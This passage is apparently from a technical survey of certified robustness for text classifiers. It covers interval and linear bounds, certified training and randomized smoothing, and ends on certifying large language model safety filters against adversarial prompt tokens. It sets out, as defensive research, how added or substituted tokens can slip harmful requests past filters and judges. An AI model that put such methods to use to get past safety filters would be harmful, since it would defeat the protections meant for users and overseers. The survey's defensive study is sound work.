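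Earlier work on images had provided the rules for affine steps and for functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations common in text networks. One is multiplying two uncertain values, as recurrent networks do when they control how much of an earlier state to keep. The smallest and largest products always occur at the ends of the ranges, so four multiplications are enough to find them. If x lies between −1 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so xy lies between −4 and 8.

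The other operation is softmax, which attention uses to turn the words' scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word's weight is highest when its own score is highest and all the others are lowest. If two words each have a score between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Treating these ranges separately would allow both weights to be 0.73, even though they must add up to 1.

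### What the calculation costs

For a 200-word review with five choices per word, the verifier reads 1,000 vectors to build the boxes. Carrying the ranges through the network then takes about as much work as running the network twice. Each extra word adds only five vectors and one box, but it multiplies the number of possible versions of the review by five. Attention compares every pair of words, so its work grows with the square of the review's length, as it does in an ordinary run.

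Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for their genetic attack.

### Where the bounds become loose

Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and consider

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

If both terms are positive, they add up to 2a, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, it is at most 2. The expression therefore never exceeds 2.

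Interval bounds give 4. Both a + b and a − b range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU can reach 2, and the verifier adds the two maxima. But the two terms can't both reach 2 at once, because the first requires b to be 1 and the second requires b to be −1. The separate ranges don't show that both terms depend on the same b.

Smaller changes don't remove this error. If a and b lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the true maximum is 0.2 and the interval bound is 0.4, still twice as large.

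Further layers can compound the error. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1, one layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and the next does the same to the result. Together they give (2a, 2b), so the outputs lie between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −2 to 2 after the first layer and −4 to 4 after the second. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32, but the interval bounds are −1,024 to 1,024. A verifier could avoid this by merging the linear layers into one, but it can't do so in general when there are ReLUs between them.

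Long texts can loosen the bounds, as deep networks can. A recurrent network updates its state once per word, so the ranges for a 200-word review pass through 200 successive updates. Even in a network that only sums its word vectors, each word's box can include a corner that matches no allowed word, and the resulting errors add up.

### Training a network to suit the bound

In certified training, the trainer includes the interval bound in the loss. Jia and colleagues minimised the average over the training examples of

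(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The small classifier has an ordinary loss of 0.08 on its review and an upper bound of 0.64, so with κ = 0.8, the value they used for film reviews, the combined loss would be 0.53. The bound comes from simple arithmetic on the network's weights, so gradient descent can lower it in the same way as an ordinary loss.

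Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, which may be too high, whereas adversarial training may underestimate that loss. Certified training therefore penalises loose bounds as well as wrong predictions, so a robust network that is hard to certify will score badly. This makes the bounds much tighter but rules out some networks that would have been robust.

The full boxes can be too demanding at the start of training. Jia and colleagues therefore shrank each box towards the original word and widened it gradually. If ε is the current fraction of the full size, the range for each number runs from

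original − ε × (original − lowest)

to

original + ε × (highest − original)

At ε = 0.5, the box for "funny" spans 0.6 to 0.9 in the first number and 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. It contains neither "amusing" nor "comic", so a bound computed at this stage would not cover replacing "funny" with either synonym. The boxes reach full size after 20 to 40 passes through the film reviews, depending on the network, and training then continues.

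Training with full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a bag-of-words network, on 1,000 reviews held out for development. These runs still raised κ gradually. When κ was also held constant, the bag-of-words network reached 66.3%, so the benefit of widening the boxes gradually depends on the rest of the training schedule.

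The choice of word vectors made a larger difference for the convolutional network. If a word and its only synonym have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box is a square whose other corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are far from both words. If a layer first replaces (x, y) with (x + y, x − y), the words move to (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the box shrinks to the line between them. Jia and colleagues gave their networks a layer that could learn such transformations. It applies an affine transformation and then a ReLU to each standard word vector, and the verifier builds the box from the results.

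When they left this layer out, or built the boxes before it instead of after it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy. Certified training also usually made the boxes smaller. Relative to the spread of each coordinate across the vocabulary, 78.2% of words with substitutes had narrower ranges in the learned vectors than in the standard ones, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

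Certified training can also reward a shortcut. The adversary could not replace words outside a 50,000-word vocabulary, so a network could have become certifiably robust by basing its answers on those rare words. Jia and colleagues deleted those words from the reviews to prevent this.

### The certified results of 2019

Accuracy after certified training, in percent:

| Collection and network | Under attack | Certified |
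|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 73.7 | 72.4 |

Together, the attack and the certificates narrow each of these networks' robust accuracy to a range of at most 2.3 percentage points. With ordinary training, interval bounds certified no more than 2.3% of inputs for the same types of network, so almost all of the tightness comes from how the networks were trained.

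The recurrent network did worst, and Jia and colleagues suggest that errors in the bounds may grow along its long chain of updates. The small gap between its two scores means the final bounds were fairly tight, so any difficulty with the bounds seems to have made the network less accurate rather than caused many missing certificates. Jia and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to detect whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the adversary could replace all the words in between with anything. The network scored 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. A long chain of updates therefore doesn't always prevent certification, though these sequences had at most ten words.

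Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. The convolutional network got only 86% of its training reviews right, less than the 89% that the ordinarily trained network got right on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues thought better optimization or tighter bounds might. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

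### A budget of changes

The boxes suit the list adversary, who may change every word. They don't suit a budget, because a separate box for each position can't limit how many positions change. If a sentence could have up to three typing errors, the boxes would also cover versions with an error in every letter.

Huang and colleagues instead started from the versions with a single change. Let x be the vector for the original sentence, formed by joining the vectors of its letters, and let d₁ and d₂ be the shifts caused by two different typing errors. The sentence with both errors is x + d₁ + d₂, which is halfway between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂. Similarly, a sentence with a third error, whose shift is d₃, is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. So for a budget of k changes, the verifier multiplies every single shift by k and takes the shape whose corners are x and the resulting points. This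 shape, which they call a simplex, contains every version with up to k changes.

Suppose a sentence has 100 letters, and a typing error in one particular letter raises the input of a hidden unit by 0.3, while an error in any other letter raises it by 0.1. The largest rise with three errors is 0.5. The simplex bound is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, while using a box for each letter gives a bound of 10.2. For this single unit, adding the three largest rises gives the exact answer, as it does for a linear classifier.

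The verifier computes the first layer's output at each corner of the simplex and records the lowest and highest value of each unit. It then uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. The simplex for the longest film-review sentence has 206 corners at any budget, because raising the budget moves the corners further out without adding more.

Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks on these bounds, gradually reducing the weight of the ordinary loss from 1 to 0.25. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy from exhaustive checking, both in percent.

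| Changes allowed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 typing errors, film reviews | 79.8 / 10.3 | 79.0 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 |
| 3 synonym swaps, film reviews | 84.8 / 69.8 | 85.0 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 76.5 |
| 2 typing errors, news | 89.5 / 65.1 | 90.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Certified training gave the highest robust accuracy in all three settings, but its lead over adversarial training ranged from 47 points for typing errors in film reviews to 2 points for synonym swaps in the same reviews. The synonym lists produced far fewer versions of each sentence, so adversarial training left much less room for improvement. The 2-point gain also came with a 3-point drop in clean accuracy.

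For the network trained on typing errors in film reviews, interval bounds verified nearly as many sentences as exhaustive checking. The bounds were very loose for networks without certified training. Word vectors that place synonyms closer together shrank the simplex and increased the number of verified examples by up to 33.2%, which suggests that much of the looseness begins at the input.

### Keeping track of shared inputs

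A linear relaxation reduces the error in the ReLU example by bounding each value with linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins the two ends of its graph. Therefore

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2

The two b terms cancel, and since a is at most 1, the bound is 3. That is above the true maximum of 2 but below the interval bound of 4. If a network's score were 3.5 minus this expression, the linear bound would guarantee a score of at least 0.5 and certify the input. Interval bounds would allow a score as low as −0.5, so they could not certify it.

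A verifier also needs a line below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, and the choice of α affects how tight the final bound is. The verifier then substitutes these lines back through the layers until it has a linear function of the original input, whose lowest value is easy to find.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied linear relaxations to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. A transformer computes three vectors for each word, called a query, a key and a value. Attention multiplies one word's query by the other words' keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. The adversary's changes can affect both factors in these multiplications, and every position's output depends on every other position.

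To bound a product xy with linear functions, suppose that x lies between p and P, and y between q and Q. Neither x − p nor y − q can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ qx + py − pq

Applying the same argument to x − p and Q − y gives

xy ≤ Qx + py − pQ

Each right-hand side is a flat plane, which the verifier can carry into the next operation.

Substituting bounds all the way back through attention takes a lot of computation, because each position depends on all the others. Shi and colleagues carried the bounds forward through attention and substituted backwards elsewhere. On small one-layer models, this mix took about 25 seconds per test instead of 140 to 180 and gave almost the same bounds.

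### What happens in deeper transformers

Shi and colleagues measured how far one word's vector could move in any direction while the verifier could still prove that the answer would not change. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer. The table gives the average distances for Yelp reviews.

| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
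|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The actual distance to a harmful word hardly changes with depth. Adding a second layer shrinks the distance certified with intervals by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrinks it by a further factor of about 300. The distance certified with linear bounds shrinks by factors of about three and two. These averages cover only ten short texts, but the same models trained on film reviews show a similar contrast.

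The standard version of BERT has twelve layers. If the distance certified with intervals kept shrinking by a factor of 300 per layer, it would be about 10⁻³¹ at that depth, far too small to be useful. This is a rough extrapolation from much smaller models, but it agrees with experimental results on BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested interval bounds using the word lists of Jia and colleagues without the language-model filter. The bounds certified 68.6% of IMDB reviews for a shallow convolutional network, but for BERT they were too loose to give any certified accuracy to report. Shi and colleagues left BERT out of their tests because they considered it too difficult to bound tightly even with linear relaxations.

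The certificates in these transformer tests are weaker than those for word lists, partly because the certified region is a ball around a word's vector, which may contain few other real words or none. A box built from a list of synonyms always contains those synonyms.

The tests also changed only one or two words. To cover two changes, Shi and colleagues considered every pair of positions separately. A 16-word sentence has 120 pairs, but covering ten changes in a 200-word review this way would mean considering about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of positions. Their bounds can allow every position to change at once, which would avoid this enumeration, but each additional position makes the bound weaker.

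Later work has tightened the bounds on individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) did this for softmax and certified more inputs for small attention networks, including a transformer that classifies film reviews.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds for products. (This is a different Liu from the study of word substitutions in BERT.) Either of two planes can serve as the upper bound on xy, and Shi and colleagues always used the same one. When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the planes are x and y. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 the product is 0.09, so the second plane, at 0.1, gives a much closer bound than the first, at 0.9. Taking the lower plane at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound would not be flat, and the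 number of planes would multiply from layer to layer. Any weighted average of the two planes is flat and valid, so Liu, Zhang and Zhao adjusted the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeded.

They tested transformers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. The optimized bounds certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. Finding the largest certified distance for a six-layer film-review model took an average of 16 minutes per test on two graphics processors, versus 11 seconds with the older method. A simpler rule that picks one of the two planes each time took 13 seconds and usually improved on the older method, but by less. Each test changed only one word, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the balls they certify may contain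 few meaningful substitutes.

### One attention head

The most recent work, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), bounds part of a larger model more precisely. The model is GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 blocks of 12 attention heads, each of which performs its own attention calculation. The paper bounds each head separately, and its bounds are tighter than linear ones on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

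Ataei also explains why the older bounds are loose. A method that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst case of each, even when no single input produces all of them. This is why the ReLU example gave 4 instead of 2. For attention, interval bounds overestimate the worst case by a fixed fraction of the output's change, however small the allowed input change. The error in Ataei's bound shrinks with the square of the allowed input change, so halving that change cuts the error to about a quarter.

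For a single head, lists of substitutes are easier than boxes. Along any chosen direction, the head's output has the form

output = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where vⱼ is the value read from word j, and wⱼ is the exponential of its attention score. Suppose that we want to know whether the adversary can push this below some number t. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, shows that this happens exactly when

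w₁(v₁ − t) + … + wₙ(vₙ − t) < 0

If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one word, so the adversary can choose the substitute with the smallest term at each position, as with a linear classifier. The verifier then tries different values of t to narrow down the exact minimum. If the word that supplies the query also has substitutes, the verifier can repeat the calculation for each of them. For 200 words with five choices each, the verifier computes about 5,000 terms for each value of t.

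Ataei proves that the problem becomes NP-hard, even with only two words, when each word can vary anywhere within a box and the query can vary too. This shows hardness for attention itself, a question Bournez and colleagues had left open.

The exact method for lists does not extend to a whole transformer. A substitute that lowers one head's output may raise another's, so the adversary can't choose the worst word for each head separately. After the first block, the vector at each position also depends on many words, so it no longer has a short list of possible values. In a text with five choices per word, the vector at the tenth word can have up to 9,765,625 values.

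## How does voting over randomly altered copies give a guarantee?

Interval bounds track every value through a network, and in a deep transformer they become too loose to use. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, alters each one at random, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A certificate then follows from the size of the majority. The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, known as the smoothed classifier, and not to the network run once on the original text.

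### Ten words out of a hundred

One way to alter a copy of an n-word text is to hide most of its words, keeping r chosen at random and replacing each of the others with a placeholder. Let p be the share of all possible copies on which the network gives the winning answer.

Now suppose an adversary changes k words. For each choice of r positions, compare the copy of the original text with the copy of the changed text. If the placeholders cover all k changed words, the two copies are identical, so the network gives both the same answer. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently. There are C(n, r) ways to choose the positions, and C(n − k, r) of them avoid every changed word, so the share of copies that show a changed word is

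Δ = 1 − C(n − k, r) / C(n, r)

At worst, the winning answer loses all of these copies, which leaves it with a share of at least p − Δ. It therefore keeps its majority if

p > ½ + Δ

For a text of 100 words with ten kept:

| Words changed | Copies that show a changed word | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | above 0.600 |
| 3 | 27.3% | above 0.773 |
| 5 | 41.6% | above 0.916 |
| 6 | 47.8% | above 0.978 |
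| 7 | 53.3% | impossible |

With seven changes, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because more than half of the copies show a changed word.

Δ depends on how many words the adversary changes, but not on which words they are or what replaces them. One calculation therefore covers all 75 million ways to choose five positions out of 100, and every word that could fill them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is about 2 × 10³¹ texts. Interactions between words don't affect the bound either, because it already counts every copy that shows a changed word as a vote the adversary controls.

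This also makes the bound pessimistic. Suppose a network makes mistakes only when two changed words appear together, as in the "tender" and "comic" example. With five changed words, only 7.7% of copies contain two or more of them, so the winning answer could lose at most 7.7 points rather than 41.6. Using the smaller figure in the certificate would require a proof that the network behaves this way.

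With more than two classes, the winning answer can stay in first place even if its share of the vote falls below half. In the worst case, a fraction Δ of the votes moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the guarantee requires a lead of more than 2Δ. If the winner has 60% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the guarantee holds for any Δ below 0.25. Requiring the winner to keep a majority would limit Δ to below 0.10.

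### Estimating the vote

A 100-word text has about 17 trillion copies with ten words showing, too many to run. But a random sample is enough, as in an opinion poll, where the margin of error depends mainly on the number of people asked rather than the size of the country.

Suppose the model labels 4,700 of 5,000 randomly altered copies "positive". The Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard statistical method, then puts the true share of "positive" labels above 0.934 with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify five changed words but not six. If the model labeled 94 of 100 copies "positive", the limit would be 0.885, which is enough to certify four.

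Random testing can miss the one bad version that breaks a guarantee, but in a vote, a few unseen bad copies can't overturn a large majority. The vote also requires sampling only copies of the original text, because Δ already limits how far the votes on the adversary's texts can differ from those on the original.

The guarantee can be wrong, because at 95% confidence there is up to a 5% chance that the sample was unusually favourable and made the limit too high. This risk comes from the single draw of copies, so it doesn't grow with the number of attacks an adversary tries. Reducing the risk lowers the limit only slightly. If we allow only a one-in-a-million chance of error, the limit for 4,700 votes out of 5,000 falls from 0.934 to about 0.922, which is still high enough to cover five changes.

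Sampling is a second source of error when the system is in use. The certificate applies to the exact vote over all copies, but the system has to estimate that vote from a sample for each text it receives. In the example, five changes could cut the winning share to about 0.518. A system that polled 1,000 copies would then return the wrong answer about 13% of the time, and one that polled 5,000 would do so less than 1% of the time.

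### How many changes a vote can survive

Keeping fewer words makes each copy less likely to include a changed word, so the certificate can cover more changes. The table gives the largest number of changes that a unanimous vote could certify in a 100-word text.

| Words kept | Most changes that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 49 |

But the network has to classify each copy using only the words that remain. If each copy keeps two words, *a warm and funny film* has ten possible copies, and three of them contain neither "warm" nor "funny", so the network has to guess on those. Certifying the result against even one changed word requires more than 90% of the vote, so all three guesses would have to be "positive".

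Long texts are easier to certify when a few words are enough to classify them. If ten words are enough to identify the topic of a 1,000-word article, a unanimous vote can certify 66 changes, compared with six in a 100-word text. This advantage disappears if the number of allowed changes grows with the length of the text. If an adversary may change a fifth of the words, each kept word has a 0.8 probability of being untouched. Three kept words are all untouched about 51% of the time and four about 41%, so each copy can keep at most three words if more than half the copies must be untouched, however long the text is.

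### Masking news and film reviews

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted this method from image recognition, where Levine and Feizi had hidden pixels instead of words. The text version, RanMASK, uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with further training on masked texts. Both models were originally trained to predict hidden words, so they handle placeholders fairly well. RanMASK ran the network 1,000 times per text to choose an answer and another 5,000 times to certify it.

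The experiments used AG News, where the task is to identify an article's topic, and SST-2, where the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. The median certified budget is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the texts have a certificate. Misclassified texts count as failures.

| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News median budget | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median budget |
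|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK certified over half of the news texts against any change to five words. The replacements don't have to come from a synonym list, and a misspelled word counts as one changed word.

Sentiment is harder because it can depend on a single word. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, hiding more than half of the words removes it from most copies. Certifying such a sentence against every one-word change would also be a mistake, because replacing "love" with "hate" changes the correct answer. Part of the difference between the two collections therefore comes from the tasks, so a tighter bound would not remove that part.

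The published budgets depend on a shortcut. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the winning answer can lose only votes it already had. Among the copies that show a changed position, let β be the share that voted for the winner before the change. The loss is then at most β × Δ, which is smaller than Δ if β is below 1. This bound is correct, but β depends on which words the adversary changes. The researchers estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found that it was very close to p, and used p in its place.

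The shortcut can fail because an adversary doesn't choose positions at random, as a small example (not from the paper) shows. Suppose a 100-word text has five key words, and each copy keeps ten words. A share of 0.416 of the copies show at least one key word. All of these vote "positive", as do 77.7% of the others, so the total "positive" share is 0.87. With β equal to p, the estimated share after five changes is 0.87 − 0.87 × 0.416 = 0.508, so the method issues a certificate. But if the adversary changes the five key words and every copy that shows one changes its vote, the share falls to 0.87 − 0.416 = 0.454 and the answer changes. A strict certificate has to use β = 1 unless the method can bound β for the worst set of positions.

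The shortcut lowers the share of the vote required for a given number of changes. For a 43-word news text with four words kept, five changes need about 0.84 of the vote with the shortcut and 0.90 without it. The shortcut can't raise the maximum budget, because even a unanimous vote needs Δ to be below ½. When Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK for *CERT-ED* on all 7,600 AG News test texts, the median budget was four words instead of five. They used a somewhat different setup, so the shortcut may not be the reason for the lower median.

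For short texts, sampling may be unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues say that hiding five of 20 words gives 1,860,480 possible copies, but that figure counts each set of five words once for every order in which they could be picked. There are only 15,504 different sets. The 43-word news text with four words kept has 123,410 copies, about 25 times the number sampled for certification. Running all of them would give the exact vote and remove the probability of error.

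Voting can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. When RanMASK hid only 5% of the words, its accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack was 68.6%, although it could certify almost no changes. The attack looks for words whose replacement slightly lowers the winning answer's score, but nearly all copies voted the same way, so small changes had no visible effect on the vote count. When the researchers averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under the same attack fell to 13.2%.

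### Sampling synonyms

The masking bound fails against the list adversary, who may change every word but only to a listed synonym, because any word left visible in a copy may have been changed. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random instead of hiding them. Each word has a sampling set, typically of 100 similar words, and *SAFER* draws one word at random from each set to make a copy.

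If the adversary replaces "funny" with "comic", the copies draw from the sampling set of "comic" instead. Suppose the two sets have 99 of their 100 words in common. A random draw then comes from the shared part 99% of the time, and the adversary's swap has no effect on those draws. If R changed words each have an overlap of q, all R draws come from shared parts with probability q^R, so the largest possible shift in the vote is

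Δ = 1 − q^R

As before, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 2Δ. The bound weakens as the adversary changes more words. With an overlap of 99%:

| Words changed | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 19 points |
| 50 | above 79 points |
| 68 | above 99 points |
| 69 | impossible |

With an overlap of 90%, the limit is six words. When words have different overlaps, the method multiplies the R smallest to get the worst case. Like the additive classifier, it doesn't need to search over combinations.

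A guarantee may still be possible when an adversary can change every word of a film review, which has over 200, because many words don't count toward this limit. The method builds sampling sets by following chains of synonyms from each word. If a chain leads to 100 words or fewer, they all become the sampling set for every word in the group. Swapping one member for another then leaves the distribution of random copies unchanged, so the overlap is 100%. Only words in larger groups weaken the bound.

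Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT while allowing the adversary to change every word that had a listed synonym. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on unchanged reviews but 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. For a convolutional network, synonym sampling certified 81.2%, against 79.7% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues in the same test. On Amazon reviews it certified 24.9%, against 14.0% for the interval method. These figures aren't comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported in their own study, which used different synonym lists.

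Larger sampling sets overlap more, but the copies drawn from them keep less of the original meaning. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.5% and a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100 words, clean accuracy was 88.1% and certified accuracy was 81.2%. With 1,000 words, the copies lost so much meaning that clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

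Ye and colleagues also prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone. For any winning share and runner-up share, some network produces those shares and loses as much as the bound allows. A tighter certificate would therefore need more information about the network and could no longer treat it as a black box.

The certificate only covers synonyms on the list. Zeng and colleagues object that defenders can't choose an attacker's list, since some attacks use 50 neighbours per word and others generate replacements with a language model during the attack. This is a good reason to prefer masking when attackers may write anything. A list is more suitable for ignoring harmless rewording, and it allows far more words to change.

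### Deleting words

Neither method covers added words, because adding a word shifts the words after it and the copies no longer match. Huang and colleagues solve this in *CERT-ED* by deleting each word independently with the same probability, such as 90%, and closing the gaps.

If the adversary adds two words, both disappear from 81% of copies, and those copies look exactly like random copies of the original. For a replacement, the old word must disappear from the original and the new word from the changed text. With a deletion rate d and e replacements, this gives

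Δ = 1 − dᵉ

and the winning answer again needs a lead of more than 2Δ. This is the synonym formula with the deletion rate in place of the overlap. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst kind of edit for this bound, so a certificate for six replacements also covers any mixture of six insertions, deletions and replacements.

| Collection | Average words | Ordinary accuracy | Deletion rate | Accuracy with voting | Median certified edits |
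|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 80% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 231 | 93.5% | 90% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 90% | 97.8% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 95% | 92.1% | 8 |

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about the same length, but the median email is certified against six edits and the median review against only two. A random tenth of the text is usually enough to identify an email as spam, but it may not be enough to tell a reviewer's opinion.

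At a deletion rate of 90%, six edits is also the most that a unanimous vote can certify. The median email had reached this limit, so the bound, rather than the network, was limiting the certificate. Raising the rate to 95% increased the median to ten edits without reducing accuracy. At 99%, the median reached 25 edits, but accuracy fell to 84.2%. At that rate, a 38-word news text loses all its words in about two thirds of the copies, and accuracy on AG News fell to 25%, no better than guessing among its four topics.

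The median certificate for SatNews covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts but takes only 5,000 runs of the network. Deletion also shortens the copies, which saves time. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with deletion and 13.3 seconds with masking, because masking leaves a placeholder for every hidden word.

Text-CRS, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, treats insertions and deletions as a combination of moving words and changing their vectors, and it limits the total distance that words move. Huang and colleagues show in an appendix to *CERT-ED* that this limit is too small to cover ordinary edits. Deleting the first word of a full 100-word text moves the other 99 words one place each and sends the empty slot 99 places to the end, a total of 198, but Text-CRS can certify a total of at most 100 for such a text. Its certificates can still cover small rearrangements, but for any text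 longer than two words they don't guarantee robustness to one deletion or insertion at an arbitrary place.

### Choosing the deletion rate for each text

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length best. At 90%, a 50-word review keeps about five words and a 1,000-word review keeps about 100, which is probably more than the network needs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts so that the expected number of kept words stays roughly constant. If the rate is 90% for a 231-word review, it is about 97.7% for a 1,000-word review. When words can only be replaced, that increase raises the maximum number of replaced words a vote can certify from six to 29.

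The proof becomes harder because adding a word now changes the deletion rate for all the other words. Even when the added word is deleted, the resulting copies have slightly different probabilities from copies of the original. But if the rate depends only on length, all texts with the same numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements have the same bound. There are 66 ways to divide ten edits among the three types, and the verifier checks each one with a formula, without running the network again.

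A rate that depended on the words might work better, since some texts repeat their main point more often than others. The researchers also give a method for this general case, but it has to evaluate the formula for every text within the budget, which is the enumeration that voting was supposed to avoid. The network still only has to vote on copies of the original.

WordDP, a method for word substitutions that Wang, Tang and colleagues published in 2021, takes its guarantee from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one entry in the data can affect a result. It had a similar problem, because in its original form it had to list all the possible substitutions before drawing a random copy. Randomized smoothing is only practical if the copies are easy to draw and their overlap is easy to calculate.

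Across four datasets, *AdaptDel* reports that its methods raised the mean number of certified edits by more than 50% on average and made the median certified set up to 10³⁰ times larger. The starting point was sometimes very low. On Yelp reviews, where the task is to predict a rating from one to five stars, the mean rose from 0.75 edits to 0.99. Accuracy there was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% for a network without voting. Ratings one star apart are hard to distinguish when only a tenth of the words remain, and when the winning rating leads the vote narrowly, few edits can be certified.

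### Prompts to large language models

An adversary who can fill 20 positions in a prompt with any tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, versions to choose from. The masking bound depends on how many positions change, not on the size of the vocabulary. Certifying 20 changes requires more than half of the copies to hide all 20, so each copy can keep at most six tokens of a 200-token prompt, or 33 of a 1,000-token prompt. A model can seldom work out what someone is asking from six random tokens, so these certificates can realistically cover only a few changes to an ordinary prompt.

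A guarantee is much easier to get if the defender knows where the extra tokens are. Suppose a filter detects harmful requests, and the adversary may add up to 20 tokens at the end. The defender can run the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter detects that request, the defender also catches the altered one. Erase-and-check, a defence from 2023, uses this idea. No vote is necessary, but running the filter 21 times makes it more likely to reject a harmless prompt. If the 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 120-token prompt, the defender would have to try removing more than 10²² sets of tokens.

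Voting also requires answers that fall into a fixed set of classes. In a multiple-choice test, the class can be the letter the model outputs. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so each would be its own class and none would win a majority. The defender needs a rule that sorts them into classes such as "refuses" and "complies", or "correct" and "incorrect". The rule may check for listed phrases or use a second model as a judge.

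The certificate then covers the model and the judge together. If the judge counts an answer as a refusal even though it contains half of the forbidden instructions, the certificate will guarantee that verdict, and the proof will still be correct. The system must also choose one answer to send to the user, and a certificate that most answers are refusals does not limit what a particular refusal contains. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, but this is less of a problem because identical copies still have the same chance of producing each class of answer, so the bound holds.

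CluCERT, a method for large language models presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses clustering to filter out altered copies whose meaning has drifted, which could produce a clearer majority. But the simple bound assumes that a copy counts equally whether it came from the original prompt or the changed one. Clustering compares copies with one another, so the same copy might pass the filter in one sample and fail in another. The votes are then no longer independent, and the usual statistical limit doesn't apply by itself. A certificate for a filtered vote therefore needs a proof that accounts for the filter.

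All the measured results above come from BERT, RoBERTa or smaller networks. The basic proof applies to models of any size, but voting takes more computation with larger ones. A service that polled 1,000 copies of each prompt would have to generate 1,000 answers, or at least enough of each to determine its class. Even with 90% of the tokens deleted from each copy, the model would have to process about 100 times as many input tokens as the original prompt contains. Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also trained their networks on altered texts. A company that rents access to someone else's model may be unable to train it this way, and a model that handles fragments poorly will produce smaller majorities and weaker certificates.

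## How far can exact checking go when few positions change?

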